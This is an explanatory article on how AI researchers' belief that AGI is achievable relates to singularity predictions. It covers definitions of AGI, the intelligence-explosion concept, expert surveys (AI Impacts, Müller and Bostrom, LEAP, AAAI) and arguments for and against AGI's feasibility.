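# AI researchers' belief that artificial general intelligence is achievable, and how singularity predictions are drawn from it

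## What is believed, what is predicted, and the steps between

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches capable people across nearly all intellectual work. Most AI researchers surveyed on the subject expect someone to build it eventually, though they differ by decades about when. A technological singularity, loosely defined, is the transformation of human life that some writers predict once AI can do the work of improving AI. Many people who predict a singularity use the researchers' belief in AGI as support.

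News coverage often combines the belief and the prediction into one claim. A typical headline is that experts expect AGI by some year and a singularity soon after. The first part reports what experts believe, which a survey can check. The second part is a forecast of how AGI would change the pace of research, and someone can hold the belief without accepting the forecast. Even the belief may be disputed, as the title of Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) shows. OpenAI's release of its GPT-6 Astra model prompted that story.

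### What counts as AGI

Much of the argument over GPT-6 Astra was about what "AGI" means. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia ("AGI has arrived"), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman ("I do think we're there"), and points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. ARC Prize, the organization behind one of the model's most striking scores, explicitly did not claim that the model was AGI, according to 吴 (Wu Jiangfeng, 2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "When has AGI really arrived?"). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term shortly before.

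OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This definition sets conditions on breadth, quality and independence, but not on consciousness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, uses a slightly weaker definition that only requires the system to equal people.

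The best-known surveys of AI researchers, run by the group AI Impacts, avoid the term "artificial general intelligence" and ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI means unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL means the point at which machines could take over every occupation completely. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, although the two definitions sound similar. Accurate reports of what experts expect can therefore differ by 69 years, depending on which median they quote.

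*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, rather than the pooled expertise of all educated people. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. It gives each a weight of 10% and counts a total of 100% as AGI. This is explicitly a definition of human-level AI and not "economy-level AI", so a system could in principle reach 100% and still lack the specialist know-how that employers pay for. A system might also do a great deal of paid work but fail a test of whether it remembers information from a week earlier.

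Other researchers set a much lower bar for AGI, or a different kind of bar. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. On that view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate, so AGI arrived several years ago. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI long before the companies adopted the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet first. By that standard, AGI has not arrived. The two researchers could agree on everything present-day models can do and still reach these opposite conclusions.

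*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) generalizes this point, arguing that "AGI" is a contested concept, like some terms in politics or art, and that more evidence about capabilities will not settle what it means. Its main example is the 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Readers largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether that counted as AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds a commercial reason for the confusion, since many definitions come from the companies selling the systems and tend to fit those companies' own products.

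Agreeing on a definition is the easy part of settling the dispute, and real disagreement remains afterwards. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates and risks even when they use the same definition.

### From superintelligence to an intelligence explosion

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at practically all intellectual work. The researchers who kept the idea of AGI alive in the 1990s expected AGI to lead to superintelligence. One of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Agüera y Arcas complained in Musser's article that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Confusing the two makes a forecast misleading, because survey answers about human-level machines are not evidence about superhuman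 ones.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. Speed alone may not produce a better mind. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. A company with a million fast copies of a competent researcher would have an enormous research staff but might still lack superintelligence.

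AI R&D automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. It comes in degrees, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists partial cases that have already happened: AI has found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, written code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve them.

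Such work can lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which in turn helps to build still better AI. Ord uses the term very broadly, whether people still do almost all of the work or none of it, and whether the gains quickly die out or grow explosively. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, follow a stricter tradition. They distinguish weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, from strong self-improvement, in which it gets better at improving. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind.

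So whether AI is already improving itself depends on the definition. Sarma and colleagues record that in February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". That is recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense, but it falls well short of the strict sense, and it does not show whether progress sped up.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that makes AI progress much faster, for example by achieving years of progress in months. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* classifies these explosions by how much of the industry AI has to take over. In a software explosion, better programs and training methods are enough on their own. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to improve chip design, and a full-stack explosion needs AI to speed up chip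 production as well. The delays differ greatly, because improving software requires training a new model, while expanding chip production requires building factories. Two people who predict "an intelligence explosion" may therefore expect very different timetables.

### Three senses of "singularity"

Zhang and colleagues call recursive self-improvement the mechanism, an intelligence explosion the process, and a singularity the end state. Ordinary usage is much looser. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings of "singularity" and warned that writers, including Vinge, often combine several. Apart from the intelligence explosion, which has its own name, three of these meanings cause most of the confusion.

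In one sense, the singularity is a point past which prediction fails. Vinge called it a point where "our models must be discarded" because minds greater than human ones would arrive. On this account, people can no more forecast what such minds would do than animals can forecast human affairs. Earlier, in 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Strictly, the claim that prediction fails concerns the limits of human foresight and does not imply any particular rate of progress.

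Another account of the singularity is based on accelerating technological change. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which each advance makes the next one easier. Kurzweil holds that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Ten doublings would multiply the rate by 1,024, and about three quarters of the century's progress would come in its last two decades. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes the singularity more specifically as the merging of human brains with AI, and predicts it will happen around 2045.

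The remaining sense comes from mathematics, where a singularity can be a date at which a quantity grows without limit. A quantity that doubles every year becomes huge but stays finite on every date. A quantity equal to 1 divided by the years left until 2040 has a singularity at the start of 2040. It is 0.1 ten years before, 1 a year before, and 100 when about four days remain, and it passes every finite number before 2040 begins. Ord shows that some simple models of self-improving AI have a singularity of this kind and others do not, and that growth can be faster than any exponential without producing one.

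Hardly anyone believes that real capabilities would become infinite. Sandberg wrote that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects it. Kurzweil said in 2005 that growth rates would remain finite and in 2024 that "singularity" is a metaphor. If a model's equation reaches infinity, it must stop describing the world at that point, and something it leaves out takes over. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss every singularity prediction as physically impossible, as critics commonly do, or to expect something to happen on the date when a formula reaches infinity, as enthusiasts commonly do.

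In a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky (MIRI, 2007) compared three senses of "singularity": accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion. They support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster who extends today's trend in computing smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the view that nobody can predict anything after that arrival and the view that progress would then suddenly become much faster. A prediction that uses Kurzweil's curves to date the singularity and also adopts Vinge's prediction horizon needs to explain how both can hold.

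### Five links from the belief to the prediction

Most predictions that begin with researchers' belief in AGI and end with a singularity pass through five claims, whether or not their authors spell them out:

1. AGI is possible.
2. It arrives by some stated date.
3. AI then does nearly all AI research.
4. This feedback makes AI progress faster.
5. The acceleration lasts long enough to produce superintelligence.

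Belief that AGI is achievable covers only the first claim on the list, and the others need different evidence. Predicted dates rest on surveys and trends. Whether AI can take over AI research can partly be observed inside frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Sarma and colleagues name the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. Whether the feedback accelerates progress depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and how long it lasts depends on limits in hardware, data and time.

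A person can accept the earlier steps and reject a later one without contradiction. An engineer might think that a brain is a physical system and that a machine could do whatever it does. This engineer accepts that AGI is possible but may still decline to predict when it will arrive. If new results persuade the engineer that AGI will come by 2040, the engineer can still expect people to keep running AI research, because choosing which expensive experiments to run takes a judgment that they will not hand over. If the engineer accepts that AI will take over this work too, the engineer can still argue that discoveries will become harder to make as fast as the artificial workforce grows, so that progress keeps the same pace. An engineer who expects a real acceleration can still expect it to end after a year or two, well short of superintelligence, because the training data lack what further improvement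 would need.

Vinge wrote in his essay that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt" that they can construct more intelligent beings shortly afterwards. That one sentence goes from the possibility of AGI to superintelligence. But he also described how the singularity might never come. The step where AI takes over the research would fail because nobody managed to automate the increasingly complex design work behind hardware. Progress in hardware would then level off, leaving the world with very powerful machines but no runaway improvement.

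Superintelligence could still arrive if one of these steps fails. AI might take over AI research before it matches people at everything else, or human researchers might reach superintelligence through steady work, without an intelligence explosion. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence with computers could be an easier route than pure AI. But a failed step would invalidate the headline's inference from what researchers believe about AGI to a singularity soon after it.

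### Where AI stands in December 2026

Some doubts about AGI rest on limits that AI has since overcome. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, according to figures that 吴 (Wu) collected. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules and the goal of unfamiliar environments, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Wu treats the lower score as closer to the ability of the model alone and the higher one as that of a whole tuned system. The model did less well on work with loose instructions and many steps, scoring 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on complex professional tasks and 41.4% on office workflows. These scores are from September, so they are a minimum for December. Arguments that AI cannot do advanced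 mathematics or handle an unfamiliar puzzle are out of date, as are any based on the 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues gave the older GPT-5 on their scale in 2025. Doubts about reliability in long and messy work still apply, as do Bach's about how much material AI needs in order to learn. Goertzel, who uses Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it still lacks a creative spark.

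## Find out whether researchers think AGI is possible at all

People reporting on what AI researchers think about AGI often confuse three questions: whether anyone can build it, when someone will, and whether present methods are enough. A researcher might be sure that AGI is possible, expect it in the 2060s and regard today's large language models as a dead end. A journalist would call this researcher a sceptic after asking only about present methods, or a believer after asking only whether AGI is possible.

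Most surveys, including the large ones by AI Impacts, are about dates. The surveys that help show whether researchers think AGI is possible are those in which people could answer "never" or give a low probability even for a distant deadline. It also matters exactly what the "never" referred to.

### Surveys that allowed "never"

In 2006, the organizers of AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College fifty years after the field's founding meeting there, polled their audience. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports some of the results. Of the 123 people who voted on when machines would simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence", 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose more than fifty years. Only 21% thought that people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought,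 and 14% thought the same about the brain's architecture. The words "every other aspect" may explain much of the gap between the 41% who chose "never" and these lower figures, since a voter could take them to include emotion or consciousness.

Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers, ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. Respondents named the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption, or ticked "never". The survey defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than the AI Impacts definition.

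| Group | Replies | 10% chance (median) | 50% chance (median) | 90% chance (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

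Two people (1.2%) ticked "never" for a 10% chance, seven (4.1%) for a 50% chance and 28 (16.5%) for a 90% chance. The last figure is easy to misquote, because someone who ticked "never" for 90% may still think HLMI more likely than not. Only the two people who ticked it for 10% thought the chance would always stay below 10%. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so the table's median of 2075 covers only people who expected the chance to reach 90% at some point.

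Another answer in the same survey suggests more doubt that HLMI is possible. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents (about 30 people) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet almost none of them then ticked "never" when asked when there would be a 10% chance of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom do not explain the mismatch. Respondents could tick several options, and some may have meant that no single method would be enough.

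The sample is a bigger problem than the wording. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 were leading AI experts, while 72 came from the AGI conferences, whose participants were already committed to the goal of AGI. Committed opponents could refuse to answer, as did Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher best known for arguing that computers cannot think as people do. He called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses. These gave no sign that the other non-respondents expected a later date, but three responses are too few to be sure.

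The same 2017 paper describes a 2016 poll that included "never" among its four answers. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. But he asked about superintelligence, so a fellow who answered "never" might still have expected human-level machines within a decade.

Self-selection is most extreme in a survey from AGI-09, a conference for people working on AGI. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that most of the 21 respondents expected human-level AI within the coming decades. An earlier summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), lists six doctoral students, five other academics, several researchers at companies and independent organizations, and a software patent attorney. All 21 gave at least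 a 10% chance of reaching some milestone toward AGI within a few decades. The milestones were passing as human in conversation, doing a third-grader's schoolwork, producing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding human intelligence.

People who attend a conference on building AGI generally already believe it is possible, so the absence of doubters there doesn't show what the wider field thinks. The survey is more useful for understanding what "human level" means. Respondents disagreed about which milestone would come first, and one thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than passing as human, because a machine would have to hide its superiority to pass.

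### The 2026 panel and its 80%

The best recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. Its eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI for that wave as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

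- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would be recognized before 2100. Assuming it is, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

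The panel's headline, that experts expect AGI by 2050, leaves out the "if". An expert who held exactly the median views would multiply each probability by 0.8, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises linearly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057.

The wording is also unusual because panelists estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI existed, not the chance that it would exist. Counting votes gives the question a clear answer, but it also makes the forecast partly about future opinion. Experts who disagree today over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI could keep disagreeing about its successors, although a definition this specific should help.

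The remaining 20% therefore covers several outcomes besides outright impossibility. AGI might arrive after 2100, cost ten times as much as a human worker, or exist without convincing most of the panel, or a catastrophe might stop the research. Since impossibility accounts for only part of the 20%, the median expert seems to think it unlikely. This is weaker than near-unanimity, but much more informative than a show of hands at an AGI conference. However, LEAP's experts are not all AI researchers, so it is wrong to call them that.

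### The 76% who doubted scaling

In March 2025 the AAAI published a report by 24 experienced researchers together with a survey of its community. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up existing AI systems would produce AGI. This widely quoted figure is about one method, so it doesn't show that respondents think AGI is impossible. Someone could give that answer and still expect one new idea to lead to AGI in ten years.

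The Decoder's headline mentions only language models, though the survey asked about current AI approaches in general. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* is closer to the survey question and attributes the 76% to a survey of 475 researchers. But according to AAAI (2025), respondents chose which topics to answer, with slightly over 55% taking the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI in physical bodies. So the 76% is probably a share of only those who answered the AGI questions. About a fifth of the 475 were students, and two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation.

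Other parts of the AAAI report suggest that its contributors doubted current methods more than they doubted that AGI is possible. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. People who specify what a machine will need don't usually mean that it can't be built. The chapter on robots and other embodied systems reports "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to agents with human-level performance or beyond. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who contributed to the report, objected that companies had made vast investments in scaling without a comparable effort to understand the results.

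The respondents were also judging the AI of early 2025 or before. According to The Decoder, the weaknesses the panel saw in those systems included poor long-term planning, no continuous learning and no structured memory of past events. Planning has since improved fast. When LEAP's eighth wave opened in April 2026, the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability would take a skilled person an hour and a half, as measured by the evaluator METR. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

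AI progressed even faster in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, on September 8, 2026. That month, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

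The 76% may still have been right. Few people outside a lab can say how much of the progress came from scaling and how much from new training methods, longer reasoning and large teams of agents, and the survey did not specify which of those count as "current approaches". But anyone who cites the figure in December 2026 as the view of AI researchers is citing an opinion about systems that newer ones have since far surpassed.

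### Why researchers think AGI is possible

The simplest reason is that people exist. A brain is a physical object, and it already does everything that AGI would have to do, so physics evidently permits such a thing. The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe, who think AGI impossible, set out a strong version of this argument in order to attack it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, break it into three steps:

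1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes over time.
3. A universal quantum computer can simulate any such system to whatever precision is needed.

The third step relies on a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. If all three steps hold, a computer could in principle do what a brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture. They add that a simulation would need to start from the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, which nobody can measure. Finally, they argue, an exact copy of one brain would show what that brain does next but would not provide a general model of how to act in an open world.

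These are good objections to simulating a particular brain atom by atom, which hardly any AI researchers propose to do. A more modest form of the existence argument is that natural selection produced brains without using equations, so a process can produce general intelligence without first having a complete model of it. The existence of brains does not show whether engineers can find such a process. Landgrebe and Smith are themselves materialists, so the dispute is not about whether the mind is something more than the brain.

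Some researchers also appeal to a theorem about neural networks. A large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired. If intelligent behavior is a function from situations to actions, some network can therefore represent it. As Landgrebe and Smith correctly point out, the theorem establishes only that suitable settings exist. It does not guarantee that training on finite data will find them, and it assumes a fixed function, while the situations people face keep changing.

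Recent progress is the other main reason, but the evidence for it is only as reliable as the tests used to measure it. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best systems scored near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models at first scored about 23% on a harder successor that used private code.

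Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests do not prove AGI impossible, but they predict that models will fail on fresh material, because models cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data. The solution to an open mathematical problem is absent from any training data, so September's result counts against that prediction. However, mathematics has fixed rules, and their theory is mainly about settings without them. Loosely specified work is the harder test, and GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on it than in mathematics.

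### Arguments that AGI is impossible or out of reach

One old argument draws on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) recounts the version that the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose later defended. Any consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic contains a formula that it cannot prove but that people can see is true. Lucas held that every machine is a formal system of this kind and concluded that no machine can be a complete model of the mind.

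The usual reply is that people can see that the formula is true only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody knows this about anything as complicated as a mind. The argument also has little bearing on AGI as most surveys define it, because a machine could outperform professionals in every desk job without proving the formula that Gödel's theorem shows it cannot prove.

Landgrebe and Smith's own argument depends on the idea of an ergodic process, one in which following a single case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps going loses about 5% a round, because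 the typical growth factor is the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.949. The average is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to one player. After 100 rounds, the average has grown about 131-fold, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has half a percent of the original stake left.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human beings and their surroundings are not ergodic either. The mathematical guarantees behind machine learning assume that the cases a system handles in use come from the same distribution as its training cases. Human life keeps producing cases from outside that distribution, so good results in training don't guarantee good results in use. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence, either by writing it by hand or by training it.

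Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantees, but a system without a guarantee may still work. People also face new situations with brains shaped by old ones. Landgrebe and Smith reply that people respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. Their case depends on the claim that a machine could have this ability only if someone first modeled the whole system that produces it in people. A reader who doubts that claim can accept everything they say about ergodicity and still think AGI is possible.

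Another objection is that AGI is possible in principle but nobody can build it in practice. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has free, perfect data on how people behave and can use any machine-learning method that anyone will ever invent. Ingenia collects pairs of a situation *s* and something a person might do in it, and has to use them to find a program *A* of limited length that behaves roughly as people do.

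The standard is very low. Call the set of all possible behaviors *B*, and the behaviors that a person might show in situation *s* *B*ₛ. A random guess is human-like with probability |*B*ₛ| / |*B*|. Ingenia's program has only to satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

where *n* measures how complex the situations are and ε(*n*) is a small margin over chance. The margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia's method does not even have to succeed every time, provided that its success rate shrinks no faster than that either.

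Van Rooij and colleagues then connect this task to a problem that computer scientists already regard as intractable. The problem starts with strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which is true. If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, it could solve this problem too, by producing a program from the strings and checking whether that program beats a coin toss. Since the bit-string problem is intractable, so is Ingenia's. The computing required would grow explosively as situations became more complex, and van Rooij and colleagues conclude that a human-like system within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely.

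*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap in the proof. The proof requires a method that can learn from any data a computer can efficiently generate, including data built to be unlearnable, but Ingenia in the story learns from human behavior, which is far more orderly. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, reflects the rules of chess. A method could learn such patterns well and still fail on the bit strings, so it would not help solve the intractable problem and the proof would fail. The argument would then show only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

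Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things machines can already do. Every step works equally well with the labeled photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection for training image recognition, in place of human behavior. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks were already doing well in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

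A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behavior. It would also have to account for the built-in biases of learning methods, some of which suit particular kinds of data very well, as convolutional networks suit images. Showing that some small part of human behavior is unlearnable would not be enough. For example, nobody can predict the messages of a person who encrypts them with a secret random key, but that doesn't prevent anyone from building AGI. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is feasible, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

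## Read the forecasts of when it will arrive

A singularity prediction depends on a date for human-level AI, and writers most often quote 2047. That date comes from AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, which also gave 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL). Other defensible choices about wording and arithmetic give 2040, 2057 or 2073 from the same answers. Anyone who relies on such a date needs to know which question people answered and how the surveyors combined thousands of answers into a single year.

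### The surveys and their results

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds. It reports forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which requires the same for every occupation.

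In both cases AI Impacts asked respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A forecast of FAOL is therefore not a forecast of mass unemployment, since people could still hold most jobs after machines became able to do all of them.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
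| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The expected date of HLMI barely moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were fourteen months apart. The 2022 survey drew on two publication venues and the 2023 survey on six. Respondents from the original two venues made up 58% of the 2023 sample and gave very similar answers to the rest, so the added venues don't explain the shift. ChatGPT's launch and a year of public argument about AI fell between the surveys.

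Expectations for specific tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 narrower milestones in both years, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Researchers moved 21 of them earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. That does not easily explain a 13-year change in the overall forecast. Either the respondents rethought what comes after those milestones, or they are unsure of their long-range dates and readily change them with the mood of the field.

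These forecasts are out of date. The paper appeared in a journal two years after the survey, and reviews such as that by Sarma and colleagues cite it as a 2025 work, so readers can easily mistake its figures for opinion from that year. The respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 came far earlier than they expected. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), more recent expert forecasts have also tended to be too slow.

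The survey also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. Some forecasters now expect a large part of it by then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, every member of a small forecasting team thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. This milestone is narrower than HLMI, and one team's forecast can't replace a survey. But the gap between that forecast and the 2023 answers is a reason to check a survey's date before using it.

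AI Impacts has since published its 2024 results, from 1,580 respondents, so the 2047 figure is now one survey out of date. The new paper's title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that the forecast dates have moved earlier again.

### Tasks or occupations

FAOL should come no later than HLMI, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every job. Yet in all three surveys the date for FAOL was more than 60 years after the date for HLMI. AI Impacts randomly chose which people got the HLMI question and which got the FAOL question, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce this result, and the gap can't come from a difference between the two groups. In 2023, when the gap was 69 years, the survey team used 1,714 answers to the HLMI question and 774 to the FAOL question.

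Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. One is that only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Anyone who thought a war or a ban might halt research had a reason to give a later date for FAOL. This could explain some of the gap, but researchers would have to think disruption very likely for it to explain all seven decades.

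The other difference is in what people were asked beforehand. The FAOL group first predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and predicted its date too. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who has just read the words "every task". If so, the FAOL answers may be more carefully considered, or they may be anchored to one extreme example. An experiment that varied the earlier questions would be needed to tell which.

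AI Impacts also estimated the date indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another 20 at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct HLMI question and far below the 93 years for FAOL. This method ignores any acceleration. It also estimates when a single area of AI will reach human-level performance, which should happen before all areas do.

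### Naming a year or naming a probability

The format of the question matters too. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% probability, which is the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half got the fixed-years framing, which asked them to give a probability for each of a set of years. Each respondent kept the same framing throughout the survey.

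Answers to the two question formats should agree, because both give points on the same curve, but they don't. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group forecast a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, and the fixed-years group forecast it by 2057. The raw answers, reported in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), also differ. People asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years, but those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of only 30%.

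The same thing happens with ordinary jobs. Among researchers asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when that chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

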